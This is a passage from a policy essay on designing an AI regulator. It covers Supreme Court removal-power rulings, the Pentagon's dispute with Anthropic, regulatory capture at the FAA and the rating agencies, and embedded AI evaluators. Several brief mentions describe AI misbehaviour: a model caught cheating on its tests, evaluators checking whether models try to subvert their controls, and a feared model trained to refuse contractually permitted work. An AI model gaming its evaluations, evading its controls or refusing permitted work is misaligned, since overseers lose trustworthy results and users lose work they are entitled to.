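The Constitution sets out how the president appoints senior officials but not who can dismiss them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court considered a law that required the Senate's consent before a president could dismiss certain postmasters. Woodrow Wilson had dismissed the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without that consent. The Court sided with the president and held that a president, who is charged with carrying out the laws, must be able to remove the people who help to do it.

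Nine years later, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* made a large exception. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed FTC commissioner William Humphrey over policy, although the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the executor. It reasoned that the FTC filled in the details of laws and judged cases, so its work was partly legislative and partly judicial, and Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss its members. Congress later created dozens of similar commissions, including ones for nuclear power and consumer products.

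Later decisions weakened this reasoning. In 1976 the Court said that suing companies to enforce the law is an executive job, and in 1983 it described writing regulations in much the same way. In 1988 it upheld job protection for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials, but admitted that even the FTC of 1935 would now count as at least partly executive. In 2010 it struck down a double layer of protection, in which the president could not freely dismiss SEC members, who could not freely dismiss the members of an accounting board. In 2020 it ruled that an agency's sole head could not have for-cause protection. Sotomayor reads these cases differently, because each left the 1935 rule in place for commissions like the FTC, and she thinks the 1988 decision extended it.

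Trump tested the rule in March 2025 by dismissing the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. His only stated reason was that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and he did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which were bound by *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision.

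Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that the FTC is executive because it writes binding rules, investigates companies and decides cases against them in-house, and sues in federal court. More generally, an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties, and the president must be able to remove at will any official who heads such an agency. The ruling left a possible exception for bodies with no executive power, and Roberts mentioned investigations that only help Congress. He did not decide whether the rule applies to specialised courts such as the Tax Court.

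On the same day, the Court ruled on Trump's attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the American central bank), over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court held by five votes to four that Congress may protect the governors from dismissal without cause. A governor must also get notice and a chance to answer the charges, and a court can keep the governor in office during a lawsuit. The Court did not decide whether Trump had good cause to dismiss Cook.

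The majority justified the exception on historical grounds. The First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, influenced the money supply without full presidential control, and the Federal Reserve is their successor. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* (2026) quotes Roberts on the nation's "tradition of central banking protected from political interference". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. Economists defend central bank independence partly because politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before an election. A similar argument could support an independent AI regulator, since politicians may want to please or punish an AI company, but the Court asked whether the founders had treated the institution as special, and the founders had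 nothing comparable to an AI regulator.

### White House review of independent agencies' rules

Presidents can also influence a regulator without dismissing anyone. Since 1981 the White House has required executive departments to send major draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which weighs their costs and benefits and asks other departments to comment. Independent commissions were largely exempt from this review until February 2025, when Trump's Executive Order 14215 extended it to many of them. The order also forbids federal employees from advancing a legal interpretation that contradicts the president or the attorney general, and it lets the White House budget office adjust how independent agencies spend their money. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

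An AI regulator's rule defining a dangerous level of hacking skill would probably go to the White House for review before the public saw the draft. The review could improve the rule, for example by catching a conflict with a military programme. It would also give companies that had failed to persuade the regulator a second place to lobby. Reviewers normally have up to 90 days and can extend the deadline. An order about a single model would not count as a rule and would skip this review, so a president who wanted to affect it would rely on the power to dismiss the regulator's leaders.

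### What Congress can still create

Congress can still set up an AI commission, but it almost certainly cannot protect commissioners from being fired without cause if they write binding rules, fine companies or block releases, because these powers are close to the ones Roberts listed. Giving the job to the Federal Reserve would be a risky way around the ruling, because the Court based the Reserve's protection on its role in monetary policy.

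A body that only tested models and published the results would have a better chance of staying independent of the president. It would resemble the investigative bodies that Roberts said could fall outside the president's control, although its position would be less certain if it could punish companies that refused access. Congress could give the testers job security and leave decisions about release to an official whom the president can dismiss. The president could then allow the release of a model that had failed its tests, but the results would be public. State regulators are another possibility because *Slaughter* does not make state officials answerable to the president, but Congress could cancel the state laws and a governor could interfere with the regulators.

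It is also unclear how well the law still protects the staff below a regulator's leaders. The Court in *Slaughter* did not decide when a president may dismiss more junior officers, and a 2026 rule makes it easier to dismiss people in tens of thousands of additional federal positions by classifying those positions as policy jobs. The rule might cover an AI regulator's senior evaluators if judging a model's risk were considered policy work.

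The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that Congress can still require Senate approval of appointments, prescribe procedures, set a quorum, or demand a supermajority so that at least one minority-party member has to agree. The report warns that such rules may leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all.

Quorums and supermajorities can also help a president who wants no regulation. When Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board no longer had enough members to decide cases. Lacking a quorum would prevent an AI commission from blocking dangerous models as well as from blocking models unfairly. Requiring members from both parties does not help if the president dismisses those from the other party and leaves their seats empty, as happened at the FTC.

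Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise to dismiss an AI commission's members only for cause. No court would enforce the promise, but breaking it would attract attention. The promise would be most reliable under a president who did not intend to interfere.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is the best evidence so far of how an administration may treat an AI company that defies it. The department began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's contract terms forbade using them for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. In February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused.

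On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. WFMD, a Maryland radio station, reported that he had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that wanted to dictate how the military fights. Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. Defence contractors could then do no business with Anthropic, even outside their military work.

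The department issued the formal designation on 3 March under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. One case went to a trial court in San Francisco. The other went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, as the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 requires. Notice & Comment noted that the department chose this rarely used law instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement.

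The government made a serious argument that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide which lawful military operations the country carries out. It also feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed. A company can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and a customer may not find out until the model refuses one, possibly while soldiers are depending on it.

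Anthropic said the government was shutting it out for disagreeing and could do the same to any contractor whose views officials disliked, according to Metz in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In late March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her, reasoning that if the department distrusted Claude, it could stop using it. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, called her decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

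The Washington court declined in April to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed one company's limited financial loss against letting judges manage how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

Lin made her ruling permanent on 27 August. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record "slim". She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech without first giving it a proper chance to respond. She wrote that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics, as quoted in Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals*. The department could still choose another supplier by lawful means.

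On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (reported in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk in the department's systems (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*). Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

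The rulings differ partly because the judges examined different measures under different laws. The evidence of retaliation is strongest for the ban across every agency and the boycott by contractors, which went far beyond protecting military systems. It is weaker for the Pentagon's removal of Claude from its own work. Officials may have had a real security concern and also wanted to punish the company.

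A government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to decide what a company may sell to others, so the dispute does not prove that an AI regulator would retaliate. But it shows that courts may be slow to settle such cases. Lin granted temporary relief less than three weeks after Anthropic sued, but her final ruling took more than five months and the Washington court's took more than six months, about half the commercial life of a typical frontier model.

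### Protections that do not depend on job security

Congress can no longer reliably protect a regulator's leaders from dismissal, so to limit the president's influence it would have to set by law the procedure for blocking a model. A president could still dismiss an official who refused to block one, but the replacement would have to follow the same procedure.

| Protection | What it helps prevent | Cost in speed |
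|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | Inventing a standard to fit one company | Months to write, but little delay once they exist |
| Reasons on the record | Finding a better excuse after the company sues | Hours for a short finding, weeks for a full one |
| Court enforcement | Punishing a company on officials' word alone | Hours or days for a temporary order, months for a final ruling |
| Expiry of emergency orders | Leaving a temporary restriction in place by default | None at first, but work at each renewal |
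| Equal-treatment rules | Singling out a company for a fault its rivals share | Days or weeks to test rival models |
| Reports to Congress | Hiding restrictions and private deals | None if the report follows the order |
| Inspectors general | Concealing pressure on staff | None, since they usually investigate afterwards |
| Secure review of classified evidence | Relying on secret claims that no outsider can test | Weeks to clear lawyers and experts, unless they already have clearance |

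Suppose a president wants Northgate's imaginary model Alder off the market because the company's founder funded an opponent's campaign. The new head of the regulator has to name a written criterion that Alder fails and explain how. American courts generally judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the Commerce Department's stated reason appeared contrived. Northgate's lawyers could argue that the regulator's reason was contrived too, and their argument would be stronger if an equally risky rival stayed on sale.

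Now suppose the danger is real and officials learn that attackers are using Alder to break into hospitals. The regulator cannot spend two weeks testing rival models. If the criteria already exist, it needs only a short written finding before it restricts Alder. Where the law requires a court order, a judge can issue a temporary one within hours, sometimes before hearing from the company, and federal rules normally limit that kind of order to 14 days. The comparison with rivals, the report to Congress and the full hearing can follow while the order is in force. Officials could still abuse this process, but only for a short time, which seems an acceptable risk for stopping the attack.

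An expiry date offers little protection if the same official can keep renewing the order. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. A better rule would require new evidence for each renewal, or a court's approval for any renewal after the first. Legislators writing an equal-treatment rule would also need to say whether "equally capable" refers to the model alone or to the whole product, because two models with the same hacking skill may have very different safeguards.

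Reports to Congress help only if members want to read them, and members of the president's own party may not. Inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within, can demand documents and interview staff, but the president can dismiss them too. Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025. A judge later found that he had broken the law by failing to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, but did not reinstate them. An inspector general may still discover that someone ordered an evaluator to change a result, but probably only after the developer has stopped offering the model.

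Classified evidence can defeat most of the other protections, because a company can't answer a charge it isn't allowed to read. Judges can read the evidence in private, but without a technical expert they may not notice that an alarming demonstration would work on any model. In the Guantánamo detention cases, lawyers with security clearances read classified evidence that their clients could not see. An AI law could likewise give clearances to a group of lawyers and independent evaluators before any dispute begins, so that they could test the government's claim over a weekend without telling the company how the government learned of the danger.

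## Capture by the regulated companies

Job protection, published reasons and court review can limit a president's influence over a regulator. They do less to limit the influence of the regulated companies, which hold most of the information a regulator needs and care more than anyone else about its decisions. Critics fear regulatory capture under nearly every plan for an AI regulator, and some accuse Anthropic of seeking it. The failures in the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX and in the grading of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis show how capture can happen and how hard it is to prove.

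### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Many of his colleagues assumed instead that governments regulate industries to protect the public, and that bad regulation is a mistake. A rule that adds a dollar to every airline ticket costs each passenger too little to fight about, but it is worth millions to a few airlines, so the airlines hire lobbyists and the passengers do nothing. Stigler thought industries mainly want four things from government: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on substitute products, and fixed prices. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had admitted no new major airline since its creation in 1938.

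Companies can influence a regulator in several ways, most of them legal. The regulator may have to rely on information from the companies because they built the product. They may pay its costs, or lobby the legislators who do. They can ask for rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. The regulator's staff may hope to work for the companies later, or may have worked for them before. Ali Bahrami ran the FAA office that certified Boeing's airliners, left in 2013 for the aerospace industry's main lobby group, and returned in 2017 as the FAA's head of aviation safety. A career like that doesn't prove favouritism, and few people outside the industry understand airliners well enough to do the job.

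Because such contacts are so common, people can accuse almost any regulator of capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has questioned drug-style approval for AI, and the historian David Moss proposed a stricter standard. An accuser should first say what the public interest requires, in terms that others could dispute, and then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's. The accuser should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

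Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from a weaker form in which the regulator still does more good than harm. Stigler wrote mostly about industries that want rules to keep out rivals. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced.

### What Boeing kept from the FAA

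Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing needed only an amended type certificate. Airlines hoped to move their 737 pilots to it with little training, and Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

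The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle of the wing against the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly.

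Congressional investigators later found that Boeing employees had planned in 2013 to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring closer scrutiny and more pilot training. A Boeing test pilot had already taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds, and the company did not tell the FAA about the slower result.

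Boeing also changed the design of MCAS during certification. MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about this, but key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training did not. That year Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

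Delegation made it easier for the FAA to miss all this. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing's own certification unit. In a company survey the same year, 39 percent of the unit members who responded said they had faced undue pressure.

### The crashes and the grounding

The FAA approved the first MAX on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. In both crashes, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS, and the pilots could not overcome it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) counts 346 deaths in the two crashes, plus a diver who died during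 the search for Lion Air's victims.

The FAA had a chance to act between the crashes. In November 2018 it issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if the tail moved by itself, but it did not mention MCAS. The next month, FAA analysts estimated that without a repair the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its working life. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

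China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the European Union on 12 March, and Canada and the United States on 13 March. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only once for each warning.

### Whether the FAA was captured or outmatched

The House committee spent 18 months on its inquiry and collected about 600,000 pages of records. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five causes the committee identified: production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest among Boeing staff who represented the FAA, and Boeing's influence over FAA oversight. The committee called the weak oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee dismissed it as partisan, according to Airline Weekly's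 *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

In a 2021 report, the Department of Transportation's inspector general put more weight on the FAA's lack of knowledge. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. FAA guidance dealt poorly with new technology added to old aircraft designs. The report also found that Boeing's certification unit was not independent enough, and that FAA engineers struggled to balance certifying aircraft with overseeing the unit.

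Boeing's concealment weakens the case that the FAA was captured before the crashes, because a company can deceive a regulator that is trying to do its job. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines and victims' families. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022. But the FAA had chosen to rely heavily on Boeing, and its managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, for example over how well the MAX's rudder cables could survive debris from an exploding engine.

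Ignorance cannot explain what happened after the FAA learned what MCAS did. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure, during the review meant to make the aircraft safe again. It also found that senior FAA officials may have obstructed the inspector general. This comes much closer to the standard that Carpenter and Moss set, since the public interest was clear and the company tried to influence the test. The FAA probably lacked expertise before the first crash and deferred too much to Boeing after it. Even so, this was weak capture, since few people would feel safer in an airliner that no government had certified.

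Besides limiting delegation, the 2020 reforms require manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS that move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and set penalties for hiding them. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but two remain open. One concerns the rule on changes to existing aircraft, which was a major issue in the MAX case.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had failed to reinstall four bolts. Investigators blamed Boeing and also faulted the FAA's oversight. The FAA limited MAX production and sent more inspectors to the factory. In September 2025 it let Boeing's staff resume issuing some of the aircraft's airworthiness certificates.

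### What issuer-paid credit ratings showed

Boeing paid the people who checked its aircraft but not the FAA, whereas banks that sold mortgage securities paid the rating agencies directly. A bank would bundle thousands of home loans and ask Moody's, Standard & Poor's or Fitch to grade the resulting security. It could show a draft to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best grade. Many pension funds and other investors could buy only highly rated securities, so banks often needed a high grade to sell them.

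Moody's revenue from complex securities rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006. In 2006 the company gave its top grade, triple-A, to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83 percent of them. Senate investigators reported in 2011 that more than 90 percent of the triple-A securities built from risky home loans in 2006 and 2007 had fallen to junk status.

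Honest error explains part of this, because the agencies' models did not allow for a nationwide fall in house prices. Companies and cities also paid for their own bond ratings, and those held up much better. Payment by the rated party therefore seems to do the most damage when a few large customers bring repeat business and nobody has a long record of how the product fails. Frontier AI has both features, since there are only about five leading developers and evaluators have had only a few years to learn how the models fail.

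### Who chooses, pays and admits AI evaluators

A frontier developer now picks its own evaluators, decides what they may see and sometimes pays them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies usually grant access under a confidentiality agreement and renegotiate it for each release. Anthropic and OpenAI offered more access in late 2026, after signing the September accord, which committed them to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

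On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR, the non-profit that caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests, had begun working inside the company. Six METR employees received desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive details from its reports but cannot veto the reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they judge.

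METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A wholly captured evaluator would be unlikely to have published that second finding. The other report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and listed the important evidence it could not discuss, but readers have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

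Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Funding is probably less of a problem. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so it can likely survive without any one developer's goodwill, although AI companies give it free use of their models. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator that knows a developer can end its access may soften a report without being asked.

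Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises the payment problem because Anthropic will pay for the evaluations of its own models. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards, and that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic admits pooled or government money would be better, but neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a harsh report could hurt a product that Accenture has built into its own business.

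Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like" access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations with narrower tasks:

- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to see whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
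- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, under terms set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

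In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire had turned the idea down.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unwelcome. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only after OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

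Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. When approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo's team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The restriction could still deter employees from speaking. The Boeing pilot who took ten seconds to respond to MCAS, for example, might have hesitated to tell an outsider if the company had to be informed first.

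Publishing evaluators' evidence and methods can partly make up for a lack of independence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it lets other scientists tell which evaluators are competent and makes it harder for a company to get away with using a friendly one. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, concedes that trade secrets will always require some redactions. A government supervisor with a right to read the unredacted report could check whether the redactions protected trade secrets or hid embarrassing information.

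### Pooled funding and random assignment

Anthropic's own framework suggested paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them at random in high-stakes cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar system run by a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The company would still pay for the audit but could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. This goes further than American rules on company accounts, under which a public company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

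A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the idea can work. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) persuaded the regulator to assign auditors at random to some of the factories, pay them from a central pool and recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown. The rechecks probably mattered a good deal, and it is easier to recheck a smoke reading than a measurement of an AI model's tendency to deceive.

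Politics may be a bigger obstacle. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a public board assign rating agencies to complex securities. The final law ordered the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it. The agencies therefore kept their customers even after a financial crisis they had helped to cause.

For AI, random assignment also needs enough good evaluators to choose from. SecureBio, which Anthropic uses, specialises in biological risks and would be a poor choice to test a model's hacking ability. A clearinghouse could draw at random within each speciality, but some specialities might have only one or two credible firms. The opt-in design is also a weakness, because a company with something to hide could decline to join. Congress could make membership a condition of selling models to the government, or of selling them at all, but requiring it for all sales would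 bring back the constitutional questions about FINRA.

The Federation's proposal responds partly to the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*. The Federation argues that if federal agencies can no longer be independent of the president, Congress should have them supervise private auditors instead of doing all the testing themselves. An administration could still pressure the clearinghouse to accredit a friendly auditor or drop a difficult one, so random assignment would protect against influence from companies better than against influence from a president.

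### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said people who wanted regulatory capture were scaring the public with dubious studies so that regulation would eliminate open models. When Amodei called for binding federal rules in June 2026, Axios expected critics to also call his frightening scenarios a marketing ploy.

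Regulation can favour large companies, as Stigler's theory of capture suggests, because the fixed costs of compliance take up a smaller share of their revenue. If reports, reviews and the staff to handle them cost $20 million a year, they would take up 4 percent of a company's revenue at $500 million a year, but 0.1 percent at $20 billion. Anthropic already writes system cards and risk reports, so a law based on them would require its rivals to adopt practices it has followed for years.

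In October 2025, Amodei answered Sacks by pointing out that Anthropic supported exempting smaller companies from California's S.B. 53 and that start-ups were among its most important customers. The thresholds in Anthropic's federal proposal also exempt nearly all start-ups. They might still cover a newcomer that had no revenue but spent more than $1 billion a year on research. Such a company would be one of the few able to challenge Anthropic, though it could presumably afford an evaluator.

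Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint. Anthropic's agency could act if a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe "even with safeguards active". A hosted model can pass this test because filters block dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so an evaluator would probably have to judge an open model as if it had none. If the largest open developers stopped releasing their best models, small companies that build on free weights would have to pay for hosted access, perhaps from Anthropic. The reply is that the extra burden reflects a real difference in risk, since no authority can recall a downloaded model. That is a good reason for strict rules on models that can help make a pathogen, but not on open models that are merely popular, so the effect on competition depends heavily on how evaluators interpret "significant".

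Lobbying figures do not settle the dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while Meta spent about $26 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A rival group, Leading the Future, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to oppose strict state rules. If spending were enough to prove capture, the evidence would be stronger for corrosive capture by the companies that want fewer rules.

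The charge is so far unproved by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Congress has not adopted Anthropic's proposal, so policy has not yet shifted in the company's favour. The company's spending shows that it wants the law but not why, and its motives may well be mixed. The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales from conviction, while bootleggers supported them because they sold more whiskey when the shops were shut. A law with both kinds of supporters can still be a good one. Legislators could test Anthropic's sincerity by asking it to accept terms that would burden it, such as evaluators it doesn't choose and paperwork that differs from its own.

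### Industry influence over the executive

Sacks made his accusation while serving in an administration with its own close ties to the industry. He is a venture capitalist, and the White House gave him ethics waivers in 2025 so he could advise on AI and cryptocurrency while keeping some investments. The New York Times counted 449 companies with ties to AI among his holdings that November. He denied any conflict of interest and disputed the newspaper's account. Michael Kratsios became the president's science adviser after working for Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz to advise on AI policy. They brought experience the government needed, as Bahrami did at the FAA.

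Donors can also reach a president more directly than a safety agency. Altman and several technology companies each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million that year to MAGA Inc., the main fund-raising group supporting Trump, and Brockman said they wanted to support policies that advance American innovation. The government treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic the following June, but nothing published connects this to the gift, and OpenAI's earlier talks with officials are a simpler explanation. A company that relies on a president's friendship can also lose its influence quickly. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election and then helped run the government's cost-cutting effort, but fell out with Trump within months.

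The sale of Nvidia's H20 chip to China is a clearer case of a company changing an executive decision. The government restricted these sales in April 2025, and Nvidia worked to reverse the restriction. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in July, and within days the company announced that officials had promised to grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. Whether this counts as capture depends on whether the sales serve the public interest. Officials argued that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while critics thought the sales would help China build better AI.

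An agency changing a regulation normally has to publish a draft, take comments and explain its choice, so outsiders can compare the final text with what each company asked for. A president can rewrite an executive order without doing any of this. Companies that lobby the White House must disclose how much they spend on lobbying and the general subjects they raise, but not their specific requests, for example whether they asked for the shorter review period in the June 2026 order.

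## What each system means for developers who seek regulation

Lobbying may win a company a shorter review or a higher threshold, but no company can choose the officials who will use a law years later. This is a particular problem for a developer that says its own products need a government veto, because the more convincing its account of the danger, the stronger the case for giving those officials the power to stop a release. Anthropic ran into this problem two days after making its request.

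### Asking for a power that someone else will hold

A developer has the most influence while Congress is writing the law, because legislators need engineers to explain what a test can measure. Once the law passes, the developer is one of the companies the regulator supervises. A statute enacted in 2027 would outlast the current president, and under *Trump v. Slaughter* each later president could replace the regulator's leaders. A developer therefore has to consider how the least friendly official likely to hold the regulator's powers would use them.

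Anthropic's warnings also stay on the record. Before selling shares to the public, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Officials can quote that line whether they have a real safety concern or a grudge. Anthropic could tone down its warnings, but then Congress would know less about the danger, and investors could sue if the company had hidden a risk it knew about.

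Staying quiet also offers developers little protection. OpenAI's June blueprint rejected a veto, but three weeks later OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to.

### Whether Anthropic got what it asked for

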